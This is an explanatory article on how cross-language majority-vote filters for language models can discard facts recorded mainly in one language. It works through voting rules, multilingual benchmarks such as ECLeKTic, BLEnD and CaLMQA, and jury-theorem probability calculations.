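# Consensus filters that suppress knowledge held only in minority languages

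## What a consensus filter across languages does

A consensus filter is a rule that keeps, prefers or trains on an answer because most of the answers or sources consulted agree with it. Developers apply such rules to large language models because, on many tasks, an answer that a model reaches repeatedly is more often right than one it reaches once. Some filters put the same question to a model in several languages and return the most common answer. This corrects many mistakes, but it can also discard a correct answer if people have written a fact down mainly in one language and the model, working in the others, gives no reply or settles on the same wrong one.

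### One question in twelve languages

German cinemas mostly show foreign films dubbed, and one voice actor tends to speak for the same star over many years. Brad Pitt's usual German voice is Tobias Meister. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to introduce its test of whether models carry knowledge from one language to another. The fact is well known on German websites, but only German Wikipedia has an article on Meister, and text in other languages contains little about his work. A model should therefore find it easy to name Pitt's German voice actor when asked in German, but may struggle when asked in another language.

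The test covers Chinese, English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Suppose a developer asks a model the question in all twelve and takes a vote. Goldman and colleagues report no such vote, so these results are invented. The model answers Tobias Meister in German. It answers Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. It answers Christian Brückner, the German voice of Robert De Niro, in Hebrew and Korean, and replies that it does not know in the other four languages. Lehmann wins with five votes to Meister's one, so a user who asked in Spanish receives Lehmann's name.

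Both wrong names in this tally belong to real people who do the same job for other American stars, so they are roughly what a well-read person would guess. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) give a real case of the same kind in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They asked a model, in Italian, where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. When the model worked through English, it named the University of Buenos Aires, the obvious guess for an Argentine lawyer, but when it worked through Spanish, it correctly named the National University of La Plata.

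### The rule, formally

A consensus filter is a function that takes a list of answers to a question *q*, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one for each of *n* languages, and returns a single answer or nothing. Any answer in the list may be blank. Diskind and colleagues describe their systems similarly, with a mechanism that selects the languages, a model that produces one line of reasoning in each, and an aggregation function that turns the results into a final answer.

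A consensus filter has to match equivalent answers before it can count votes. "Tobias Meister" in Korean script and in Latin script should count as one name, and software can usually make such matches for people, dates and numbers. Local knowledge is harder to match. According to *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*, most indigenous plant and animal names in that country lack established translations into English or Tok Pisin, a national lingua franca. A filter may therefore treat two answers about the same bird as a disagreement and count them separately.

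Let *N(a)* be the number of languages in which the answer is *a*. A strict majority rule returns *a* only if *N(a)* is greater than *n*/2, and otherwise returns nothing. A plurality vote returns whichever answer has the largest *N(a)*, even if that is less than half. A confidence-weighted rule attaches a weight $w_i$ to each answer and returns the one with the greatest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

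The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, the formula is a plurality vote. The weight might be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or a developer's estimate of how reliable text in that language is on the topic.

Both the choice of rule and the treatment of blanks affect what the filter keeps. The table applies each rule to the dubbing question, first as if the model answered only in German, then with the invented tally.

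| Rule | The other eleven languages are blank | Five languages share a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Strict majority of all twelve languages | nothing | nothing |
| Strict majority of the languages with an answer | Meister | Lehmann |
| Plurality | Meister | Lehmann |
| Weighted: German 0.9, others 0.3 | Meister | Lehmann |
| Weighted: German 0.9, others 0.15 | Meister | Meister |

Blank answers can defeat the correct answer only when the rule requires a majority of all the languages consulted, including those that gave no answer. In that case, the filter at least asserts nothing false. Under the other rules, blanks do no harm, and the damage comes from a wrong guess that several languages share. Weighting answers by confidence can save the German answer, but only if its weight *w* is greater than *kv*, where *k* is the number of matching wrong answers and *v* is the weight of each. Against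 five matching guesses, the model has to be more than five times as confident in German as in each of the other languages.

### From repeated sampling to voting across languages

Voting over a model's answers began within a single language. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) built on the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The method sampled 40 such responses to each question and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. The paper called this a majority vote, though an answer could win with less than half the votes. On school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

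A hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer. The method assumes that faulty routes, by contrast, are likely to "be diverse and lead to random errors", as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts it. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic, where a calculation can go wrong in many ways, but much less plausible for the dubbing question, where a model that lacks the fact has only a few famous names to guess from.

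Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each answer by the probability the model gave it. Adjusted for the length of the text, the weighted sum scored 74.1%, almost the same as the plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. They then divided each answer's total by its number of votes, so that an answer found once with high probability could beat an answer found thirty times. A consensus filter would need a rule like this to keep a single-language fact, one documented in one language and nearly absent from text in the others. On the mathematics problems, accuracy under this rule fell to 22.1%, far below the model's accuracy without voting. The test used a 2022 model on arithmetic, and confidence may be more informative for other models and questions, but the result shows how much of the benefit came from counting votes.

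*Cross-lingual Prompting* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes a vote across languages instead of across many samples in one language. The model restates the problem step by step in a chosen language, solves it from there, and repeats this in other languages. The most frequent answer wins. With GPT-3.5, on school mathematics problems in ten languages, average accuracy rose from 70.6% for a single line of reasoning to 76.7% for the vote, about 4.5 points better than ordinary self-consistency. The largest gains were in Telugu (from 38.8% to 52.0%) and Bengali (from 64.8% to 75.2%), so in its original use the method helped speakers of languages that the model handled badly.

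A mathematics problem, however, has the same answer in every language, and no community has evidence about it that others lack. Some communities do have such evidence about facts of the world. Diskind and colleagues applied the vote to factual questions, including those of Goldman and colleagues, and compared it with a "minority-aware" rule meant to keep a correct answer that appears in only a few languages.

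### Where the rule can act

In the dubbing example, the filter acts last and only chooses which answer the user sees. The model still contains the link between Pitt and Meister, and a German speaker who asks it directly, without a vote, will still get the right name.

A developer can also use the winning answer as a training target, adjusting the model until it gives that answer in every language. The model would then learn to answer "Manfred Lehmann" in German as well. After enough of this training, changing the voting rule would not recover Meister's name, because the model would no longer give it in any language.

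The filter can also work on text instead of a model's replies. Claims in documents then count as the votes, and the filter keeps a claim if documents in several languages repeat it. A developer who cleans training data this way removes the German pages before training starts. A search system that ranks sources this way leaves the pages online but excludes them from the evidence for a particular answer. The rule is the same in every case, but the loss is hardest to notice and undo when the filter is applied to training data, because no record of a rejected answer exists unless the developer keeps one.

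### Missing knowledge, failed retrieval and suppression

A user who receives the wrong name cannot tell why. The model may never have learned the fact. It may have learned it from German text but be unable to recall it when asked in Spanish. Or it may have produced the right name in German, and the filter discarded it. The filter suppresses knowledge only in this last case, so blaming it for every wrong answer about local matters would greatly overstate its effect.

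The usual way to tell these failures apart is to turn off the filter and check the model's answer in each language. If the model cannot name Meister even in German, it probably lacks the fact. If it names him in German but not in Spanish, the failure is in retrieval. If the record of votes contains "Tobias Meister" but the output is "Manfred Lehmann", the filter caused the error.

Failed retrieval was common, at least in the models of early 2025. Goldman and colleagues tested eight models on facts that each could give in the language of the original Wikipedia article. The best, GPT-4o, could give only 67% of those facts in other languages. They also gave a smaller Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, varying amounts of help, and counted a success when it answered correctly in both the source language and the language of the question. It succeeded 34.5% of the time without help and 41.4% when the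 prompt named the source language. Naming the language does not supply the answer, so most of that gain presumably came from knowledge that the model already had but had not retrieved. With the article itself in the prompt, success rose to 94.3%, which shows that the model understood the questions. It does not show how many of the remaining facts the model had never learned and how many it knew but could not retrieve when given only the language's name.

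Diskind and colleagues found that, on the same set of questions, at least one language produced the correct answer about 79% of the time, while the majority vote returned it about 53% of the time. The 26-point gap is an upper limit on how much knowledge the vote suppressed. As they point out, the 79% figure may be optimistic, because with many attempts one may be right by chance rather than through knowledge.

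These failures can also cause one another. In the dubbing example, the filter discards Meister because retrieval failed in the other languages and produced wrong names, which counted as votes. Better retrieval would have prevented the suppression without any change to the filter's rule. Suppression can also cause missing knowledge. If a filter removes a fact from training text, the next model never learns it, and anyone who inspects only that model will find no trace of the filter.

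### Minority languages and minority answers

The word "minority" can be confusing here because it can describe either a language or an answer. A minority language is one spoken by a smaller or less powerful group within a society. A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training models, however many people speak it. A minority answer is one given in fewer of the consulted languages than some rival answer, and it may be right or wrong.

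German is the majority language of Germany and has an enormous body of digital text, yet it gives a minority answer in the example. English can too. Goldman and colleagues drew 39 of their 384 original questions from articles that existed only in English among their twelve languages, and the other eleven could outvote English on any of these questions. A language can also have many speakers but little text online. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) contrasts Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and very little presence online, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence. The paper places 27% of the world's 7,613 living languages in the same category as Javanese, called "Invisible Giants". The name is somewhat exaggerated, because a language qualifies if it is above the median in vitality and below the median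 in digital presence, which requires far fewer speakers than Javanese has.

The distinction affects what the experiments can show. The twelve languages that Goldman and colleagues used and the seventeen that Diskind and colleagues used are all national or official languages with a good deal of text available. A fact recorded only in Javanese is excluded before any filter rule applies, because neither set includes Javanese. Evidence on how filters treat minority languages in the strict sense is therefore mostly extrapolated from what happens to facts in German, Hebrew or Hindi. Smaller languages probably fare worse, since a model with less text to learn from will more often lack the fact altogether, but in those cases the filter has no fact to discard because the model never learned it.

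### How much knowledge exists in one language

A consensus filter would matter little if almost everything worth knowing appeared in many languages. Hecht and Gergle (2010), in *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, tested that assumption on Wikipedia. They called it the global consensus hypothesis, which holds that encyclopedic knowledge in every language covers roughly the same concepts in nearly the same way. They took the 25 largest language editions of mid-2009, about 11 million articles, and grouped articles on the same concept by following the links between editions. More than 74% of the concepts had an article in only one language, and 6,966 concepts (0.12%) had one in all 25.

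Missing links between editions would exaggerate such a result, so bilingual coders searched by hand for equivalents the method had missed. They found them for 2% to 8% of articles, depending on the language pair. Even if the highest rate applied to every pair and every missing link belonged to a supposedly single-language concept, 68.2% of concepts would still appear in only one language. The English edition was more than three times the size of the German one but covered only about half of its concepts. Some earlier researchers had found the same low overlap between English and German and concluded that something must be wrong with the links. They assumed that editions should largely agree, which is also the assumption behind a consensus filter.

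These figures count topics with articles, and a topic without its own article may still appear in a sentence in another one. Many of the topics are also minor, and a fair number are English-only, such as Hecht and Gergle's example of the Lansing Lugnuts, a minor-league baseball team. So the 74% does not measure the share of human knowledge at risk from a vote. But editions also differ within the topics they share. In pairs of articles on a concept that all 25 editions cover, the article with more links contained on average only 41% of the links in the other.

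More recent work compares individual facts. *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows readers of English Wikipedia what the French, Russian and Chinese editions add. Its 21 test users had mostly been unaware that the English articles had gaps. In one example, only the Russian edition mentioned an association between Apple's Tim Cook and the Russia–Ukraine war. Cook is known internationally, so a fact that appears in only one language is not necessarily of only local interest.

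Outside encyclopedias the share may be just as high. In 2021 Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte studied 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species among speakers of 236 indigenous languages. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*, more than 75% of the uses were each known to speakers of only one language. The study covered only North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, although the summary's opening lines suggest it covered the whole world. A larger study of the Amazon basin, *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026), found a similar proportion. It gathered 90,536 reports of plant use from 700 publications and found that 74% of the uses were each specific to one culture.

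That proportion partly reflects where botanists have worked. Five peoples account for 47% of the reports, and half of the Amazon's Indigenous groups do not appear in the literature, so some uses may look unique only because nobody has surveyed neighbouring groups. The total is also too low, since the undocumented groups presumably have uses of their own.

The figures describe knowledge that speakers of one language hold, not facts documented in one language. Indigenous cultures pass most of this knowledge on by word of mouth, and most of the world's nearly 7,400 languages have no written record. Where text exists, it is often a botanist's publication, so a language model's training data would describe the plant in the botanist's words rather than those of the people who use it. For example, *Ethnobotanical inventory of medicinal plants used by Cashinahua (Huni Kuin) herbalists* lists 467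 kinds of medicinal plant known to herbalists in the Peruvian Amazon, including 79 species for which no one had previously documented a medical use. Until researchers recorded the herbalists and a native speaker transcribed the recordings in Hantxa Kuin, the community's language, this knowledge existed only in speech, so a filter that compares texts could neither keep nor discard it.

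## What makes a culturally specific answer correct, and how it is tested

A filter suppresses knowledge only if the answer it discards was right, so researchers need an independent way to check which answer is right. The best way depends on the kind of question. "Culturally specific" can mean several things, and agreement between languages is stronger evidence of correctness in some of these senses than in others.

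### Four kinds of question

A *universal fact*, such as the boiling point of water at sea level, has the same answer everywhere, and people have written it down in many languages.

A *single-language fact* also has the same answer everywhere. The answer to the dubbing question is Tobias Meister whether the person asking lives in Berlin or Lima.

A *locale-dependent question* has different correct answers in different places. The correct number to dial for an ambulance is 112 in Germany, 119 in Japan and 911 in the United States.

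A *contested empirical claim* is a claim about how the world works that communities disagree on, such as that a traditional remedy cures a disease. The claim is either true or false, even if nobody has checked.

Defending one language's answer against eleven others does not require relativism, the view that the same claim can be true for one group of people and false for another. Let $v(q, c)$ be the correct answer to a question *q* about a place *c*. For the ambulance question, *v* changes with *c* because the wording leaves out the country. Once the question names the country, the answer is the same for everyone, and a German who thinks that people in Japan dial 112 is mistaken. For a single-language fact, *v* does not change with *c*, and the fact differs from a universal one only in how many people have written about it. The truth of a contested claim does not vary by place either, although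 the number of people who believe it does.

| Kind of question | Does the correct answer vary by place? | What a filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Universal fact | No | Count the votes of all languages |
| Single-language fact | No | Give most weight to the language in which the model has evidence |
| Locale-dependent question | Yes | Settle the place, then compare only answers about that place |
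| Contested empirical claim | No | Look for direct evidence, and report belief as belief |

If a developer asked a model the ambulance question in the twelve languages from the dubbing example without naming a country, 112 would probably win, since it works in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Portugal. A user in Tokyo would then get the wrong number, although every vote for 112 was correct for some country. The outvoted answers would also be correct elsewhere, so voting would remove no errors, and the system would still need the user's location.

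Contested claims need more care because they often accompany a single-language fact. Suppose that herbalists in one Amazonian community treat malaria with tea from a certain bark. Their use of the tea is a single-language fact, and their own word is the best evidence for it. Whether the tea cures malaria is a separate question. The herbalists' experience with patients is some evidence, but a good clinical trial would outweigh it, just as it would outweigh the popularity of a remedy known in fifty languages. Filtering out both claims would lose a true report about the community, but keeping both may lead a sick person to rely on an untested tea.

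Sometimes the local belief is false. Many people in South Korea, for example, have believed that an electric fan left running overnight in a closed room can kill someone sleeping there. A vote across languages would correctly reject this belief.

A small change in wording can turn one kind of question into another. "Who dubs Brad Pitt?" is locale-dependent, since each country that dubs films has its own actor. Adding "in German" makes it a question about a single-language fact. Goldman and colleagues had annotators make such changes by hand when they built ECLeKTic, the test that includes the dubbing question. For example, a Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor* became one about the Israeli adaptation. Users' own questions aren't labeled by kind, so a filter that works on them would need an automatic way to make these changes.

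### Answers taken from one Wikipedia edition

ECLeKTic's questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of its twelve languages. For each language, Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 such articles from July 2023 that had at least 100 views that year. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators kept a question only if it made sense without the article, concerned something particular to that language's speakers, and would still be answerable after translation. This left 384 questions, from 16 in German to 64 in Hindi, and the team translated each into the other eleven languages.

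An answer counts as correct if it matches what the article states. The annotators did not compare the article with a second source, which would be hard to find for many of these topics. The test therefore relies on a single source in one language, which a consensus filter is designed not to do. That seems reasonable for articles with a steady readership, but a few of the "correct" answers are presumably wrong.

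The test has two scores. Let *D* be all pairs of a question and a language in which the model answers it. Let *K* be the pairs whose question the model gets right in its source language, the language of the original article. Then:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{\text{pairs right in both languages}}{|D|} \qquad \text{Transfer} = \frac{\text{pairs right in both languages}}{|K|}$$

A model that names Meister in German and French but not in Spanish gets credit for French but not for Spanish. If it names him in French but not in German, it gets no credit, because the test counts the French answer as a lucky guess.

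The two fractions have the same numerator, so the overall score equals the transfer score multiplied by |*K*|/|*D*|, the share of facts that the model can give in their source languages. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score therefore gives this share. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%, so its share was about 64%. GPT-4o's share was about 58%, but its transfer score was slightly higher. The share for the small open model Olmo 2 7B was only about 9%. Larger size mainly increased this share. In the Qwen 2.5 family, going from 14 billion to more than 70 billion parameters added only about seven points to the transfer score, while the overall score kept rising.

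Newer scores are higher, but part of the rise comes from how the transfer score works. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ECLeKTic, asking each question ten times in each language with web search off. It points out that a model can treat all languages equally and still get a low transfer score. If a model answers a question correctly half the time in every language, a right answer in German is matched by a right answer in Spanish only half the time, so its transfer score is 50%. As the model becomes more reliable in the source language, the score rises even if the gap between languages stays the same.

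An alternative measure, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, is the slope of a line through zero that predicts a model's accuracy in other languages from its accuracy in the source language. A score of 100 means no loss.

| Model | Right in source language (%) | Right in other languages (%) | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
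| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |

The percentages for other languages include answers to questions that the model got wrong in the source language, so they are not overall scores. The transfer score rose by 12 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, mostly because the newer model knew more. The HAT score rose by about three points, which is within the margin of error. Bajpai and colleagues describe progress on ECLeKTic as stalled, although models had nearly closed the gap between languages on school mathematics and on a set of academic exam questions. They also consider recall without search less important in practice, because search is easily available. That is fair when the search tool finds the German page and the system relies on it.

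Losses were greater between languages with different scripts, where the average HAT score was 62, compared with 79 for languages that shared a script. In a vote, a German fact is therefore likely to get some support from French or Indonesian, while a Korean fact will more often get none from other languages. Script does not explain all of the losses, though. In the 2025 results for Gemini 2.0 Pro, facts from Hindi transferred to other languages 79% of the time on average, but facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 60% of the time.

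Results for single pairs of languages are unreliable because they are based on so few questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored from 23.5% on Portuguese facts asked in Japanese to 100% on German facts asked in Indonesian. The 100% score is based on at most 16 questions, and 23.5% would match four right answers out of 17.

Some questions are also easy to guess. One asks which country the radio station AFN Bremerhaven was in. A model that has seen no text about the station can infer Germany from the city's name, so a correct answer in twelve languages isn't evidence that knowledge has transferred between them.

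A deeper problem is that nobody outside the companies that build models knows what text a model learned from. ECLeKTic assumes that if only German Wikipedia has an article, the model saw the fact mainly in German. To check whether their choice of obscure articles mattered, Goldman and colleagues built a second set of 964 questions from popular pages missing in at least one edition. The ranking of models stayed much the same, and the best overall score was 36.7%. This suggests that obscurity was not the main cause of the low scores, but the second set depends on the same assumption about Wikipedia.

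*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids the assumption by using invented facts. Because the facts are fictional, the researchers can control how often each one appears in each language of a bilingual model's training text. They compare the accuracy gained from an exposure in the other language with the accuracy gained from an exposure in the same language. The score is 100% if both help equally and 0% if text in the other language does not help.

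A model's score for sharing knowledge between languages can vary considerably with the choice of questions and set-up, so no single percentage describes how well it does this. The small open model Qwen 2.5 7B had a transfer score of 75% on *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), whose questions concern music, films and sport, but 24% on ECLeKTic.

ECLeKTic's most serious limit for studying minority languages is still that its twelve languages are all well documented. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) divides these languages into those with more text and those with less, and measures transfer from the better-resourced languages to each group. Under the paper's own scoring method, GPT-5 reached 45.8% for the languages with more text and 45.3% for those with less. This small difference does not show that the amount of text is unimportant, because the set probably contains no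 language with little enough text to reveal an effect.

### Answers from local people

Much everyday knowledge never reaches an encyclopedia, so Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected it by asking people. Their test, *BLEnD*, covers 16 countries and regions and 13 languages, including Amharic, Assamese, Hausa and Sundanese. Native annotators wrote 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as which street food people like. The team dropped questions that applied to only one country and added the name of each place to the rest. A question that names Assam, for example, has the same correct answers wherever it is asked.

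Five annotators answered each question for their own region, giving up to three short answers. They had to be native speakers who had lived there for more than half their lives, a condition the team could not fully meet for North Korea. Reviewers then removed answers that came from a misunderstanding, merged different wordings of the same answer and counted the votes.

BLEnD has two formats with different rules. In the short-answer format, a model's reply *y* to question *q* is right if it contains any answer in the set $A_q$ that the annotators gave:

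$$s(q, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } a \in A_q \text{ appears in } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A region's score is the percentage of questions with *s* = 1, excluding questions that three or more annotators could not answer. An answer needs only one annotator's vote to be correct. The multiple-choice format exists only in English. Its correct option is the answer with the most votes, and its wrong options come from other countries.

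This second rule is itself a plurality vote, and it can drop the answers of minorities within a culture. When asked which holiday brings families together in Northern Nigeria, annotators gave Eid four votes and Christmas three. The short-answer format accepts either, but the multiple-choice key keeps only Eid. When asked which language schools teach besides English, annotators in Ethiopia gave Amharic four votes and Oromo one, and those in Mexico gave French four and Nahuatl one. The rule drops Oromo and Nahuatl, although the annotators who named them may well have been right.

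The short-answer rule keeps these answers but also lets in bad ones. One Iranian annotator answered "English" to the question about languages other than English, and the answer is still in the published example. The rule also favours a model that lists many possibilities, since only one has to match. Designing BLEnD thus involved the same choice as designing a filter, between losing correct minority answers and accepting errors. On average the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of five, so disagreement was common.

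Five annotators is also a very small sample. All five for Ethiopia were men under 40, and four had a master's degree. All five for Assam were women. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes came from the same locality and that the answers may not represent the whole country.

Even with these flaws, the differences between regions are too large to be explained by the choice of annotators. The 16 models tested in 2024 averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Models did better in the local language for regions where it was Spanish or Chinese, but better in English for regions where it was Amharic, Azerbaijani or Sundanese. A filter that always chose the local-language answer would therefore often choose the worse one, because a model may know more about Ethiopia from English text than from Amharic. *Cross-Lingual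 Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) later used BLEnD to measure the effect of training a model on its own most consistent answers.

Two countries that share a language can also have different correct answers to the same question. Asked in Korean, GPT-4 scored about 32 points higher on questions about South Korea than on questions about North Korea. Many of its wrong answers about the North described life in the South, some in words that only South Koreans use.

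Countries are also a poor substitute for cultures. BLEnD treats West Java separately from Indonesia but uses one set of answers for all of Ethiopia. The newer test in *MMAC* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Teams of native speakers in eight Asian countries, all resident there for more than ten years, wrote its 27,000 questions in ten languages. The test includes all four of Singapore's official languages but only Hindi and English for India, where Hindi was chosen from 22 official languages because it has so many speakers. A fact known mainly to speakers of Santali or Manipuri could appear only if someone on the Indian team happened to know it.

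Zheng and colleagues made it harder to succeed by guessing. They recorded the facts needed for each answer, and in one mode the model must explain its choice, so they can check whether a correct answer rests on those facts. Most of the 14 models they tested scored below 50%. However, the strongest were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were no longer new when the results appeared in July 2026.

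### Exam questions that depend on culture

Developers often test models in other languages by translating MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. To study how much of the exam depends on culture, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Global MMLU*, had 200 annotators review 2,850 of its questions and mark any that required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. The annotators marked 28% as culturally sensitive, including a question about voting behaviour in the United States, and the rest were classed as culturally agnostic. Of the marks for a particular culture, 86.5% were for Western culture. The team also released the whole exam in 42 languages, and people checked or produced many of the translations.

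They then ranked 14 models on all the annotated questions and again on each part. They reported an average change from the full ranking of 3.7 positions on the agnostic questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. The second number is presumably the total for all 14 models in each language, which would mean a typical model moved by about half a place. It cannot be an average per model, because even reversing a list of 14 moves each entry by only seven places on average.

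The comparison may also overstate how stable model rankings are on the culturally agnostic questions. These questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them will resemble the full ranking. The sensitive and agnostic questions also differ in subject. Annotators marked 68% of humanities questions as culturally sensitive but only about 3% of those in science and engineering, so a model could move up the sensitive ranking because it is good at history in general.

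Global MMLU gives good evidence that a translated exam rewards knowledge of the West. It is much less useful for studying what a consensus filter discards, because Singh and colleagues kept the original English questions and added no new culturally specific ones. Facts about American elections are culturally sensitive by their definition, but people have written about them in many languages, so a vote would usually keep them.

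### Questions in the smallest languages

*CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to covering the languages in which a filter might do the most harm. It contains 1,471 questions in 23 languages, each more likely to be asked by speakers of its language than by others. For eleven larger languages, the researchers took real questions and answers from web forums. For twelve smaller ones, where such forums are scarce, they hired native speakers to write questions about their own region. These include 75 questions in Fijian, 53 in Kirundi and others in languages such as Afar, Samoan and Wolof. Each question needs an answer of a paragraph or more.

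Native speakers wrote the questions, so the topics do not depend on what Wikipedia covers or what English examiners consider important. But the test provides hardly any way to check whether an answer in a small language is right. Of the twelve small languages, only Kirundi has reference answers. The automatic scores measure whether the model replied in the right language and avoided repeating itself, not whether the reply was true. Kirundi has no automatic scores because the software could not reliably recognise the language. In Afar, most of the models replied in the right language less than a third of the time.

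Native speakers of five languages also checked some answers by hand for factual errors and omissions. Answers to culturally agnostic questions were twice as likely to receive the higher ratings. But those questions were mostly about science, so the difference may partly reflect the topic. Long answers would be harder for a filter to match than names or dates, since two correct paragraphs may share few words or facts.

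Arora and colleagues left out the other reference answers because collecting them would have been too expensive. They paid $2 for each answer in Kirundi. At that rate, answers to the remaining 495 questions in small languages would have cost about $1,000, although finding people who could write and check them in Afar or Tongan may have been harder than paying them.

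## When agreement supports an answer and when silence counts against it

Most questions people ask a language model have no reference answer, so a developer checking whether the model is right may have little to go on except how often its answers agree. Agreement can be strong evidence or nearly worthless, and probability theory explains the difference fairly exactly.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

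The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose that *n* voters, an odd number, choose between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem has two premises:

- Competence: each voter picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*, and *p* is greater than ½.
- Independence: learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is right.

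The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which rises with *n* and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time. For larger groups, List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give 75% for 11 voters and 98% for 101. They also point out that the theorem works just as dramatically in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

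A fact the model knows in only one language breaks the competence premise, which is that each voter does better than chance. Asked to choose between Tobias Meister and Manfred Lehmann as Brad Pitt's German voice, the model picks Meister in German but may do worse than a coin toss in languages where it guesses the more famous name. Each such language added to the vote makes the majority less likely to be right.

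The independence premise is doubtful too. Voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls common causes. A model generates its Korean answer without access to its French one, but the same training produced both.

One way to justify assuming independence is to consider one type of question at a time, which holds the shared evidence fixed. The remaining differences between voters may well be independent. But the voters then have to be competent on every type of question, including those where the shared evidence is misleading, and they almost never are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises of independence and competence are therefore hardly ever justified together.

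Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a weaker theorem that avoids this problem. It allows competence to vary with the type of question, provided competence exceeds ½ by any given margin at least as often as it falls below ½ by that margin. Larger groups still do better on average, but they never become infallible. Their accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share on which it favours neither side.

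Suppose that on 85% of two-option questions, a model is right nine times in ten in every language. On the other 15%, a tempting wrong answer makes it right only one time in ten. Asked in one language, the model is right 78% of the time overall. A filter that takes the majority vote of eleven independent answers raises this to 85%. But it lowers accuracy on the misleading questions from 10% to about 0.03%, a drop that a developer who measured only the average would miss.

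### Many possible answers

Few questions have only two possible answers. List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting over any number of options. Their version requires each voter to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, which is possible even if voters are right less than half the time. If votes are independent, the correct option is more likely than any other to win, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

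With enough voters, a filter can find the correct answer even when each voter is usually wrong. Suppose each voter chooses among five options, picking the correct one with probability 0.3, each of three wrong ones with probability 0.2, and the last with probability 0.1. With 301 voters, the correct option wins outright 98% of the time. With 11 voters it wins outright only 36% of the time, so a filter that consults a dozen languages cannot rely on results for very large electorates.

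List and Goodin's sample calculations also show how much the distribution of errors matters. In one case, voters are right 40% of the time and choose the most popular wrong option 35% of the time. In another, voters are right 35% of the time but choose each wrong option no more than 20% of the time. With 51 voters, the correct option wins outright 61% of the time in the first case and 88% of the time in the second.

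### Two languages against ten

Suppose a developer asks a model the same question in twelve languages. The model recalls the correct answer in two and guesses wrongly in the other ten. Each guess has probability *d* of being the *shared default*, a wrong answer that the model tends to give in many languages when it cannot retrieve the right one. The other wrong guesses all differ from one another, so each gets one vote.

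The correct answer has two votes. It wins outright if no more than one of the ten guesses is the shared default:

$$P(\text{correct answer wins}) = (1-d)^{10} + 10\,d\,(1-d)^9$$

| Result of the plurality vote | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins outright | 91% | 15% |
| Correct answer ties with the default | 7% | 23% |
| Default wins outright | 1% | 62% |

The model's knowledge is the same in both columns, and only the chance that its guesses coincide differs. A rule that requires a strict majority of all twelve languages needs seven votes, so it rejects the correct answer in both cases. It nearly always returns nothing, although with *d* = 0.3 it returns the default about 1% of the time.

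How widely the errors are spread can matter more than how many languages the model guesses in. With 20 guessing languages and *d* = 0.05, the correct answer wins outright 74% of the time, compared with 53% for five guessing languages and *d* = 0.3. But even at *d* = 0.05, 60 guessing languages give the default three votes on average, and the correct answer wins 19% of the time. A rough guide is to compare the number of languages that give the correct answer with the number of guessing languages multiplied by *d*.

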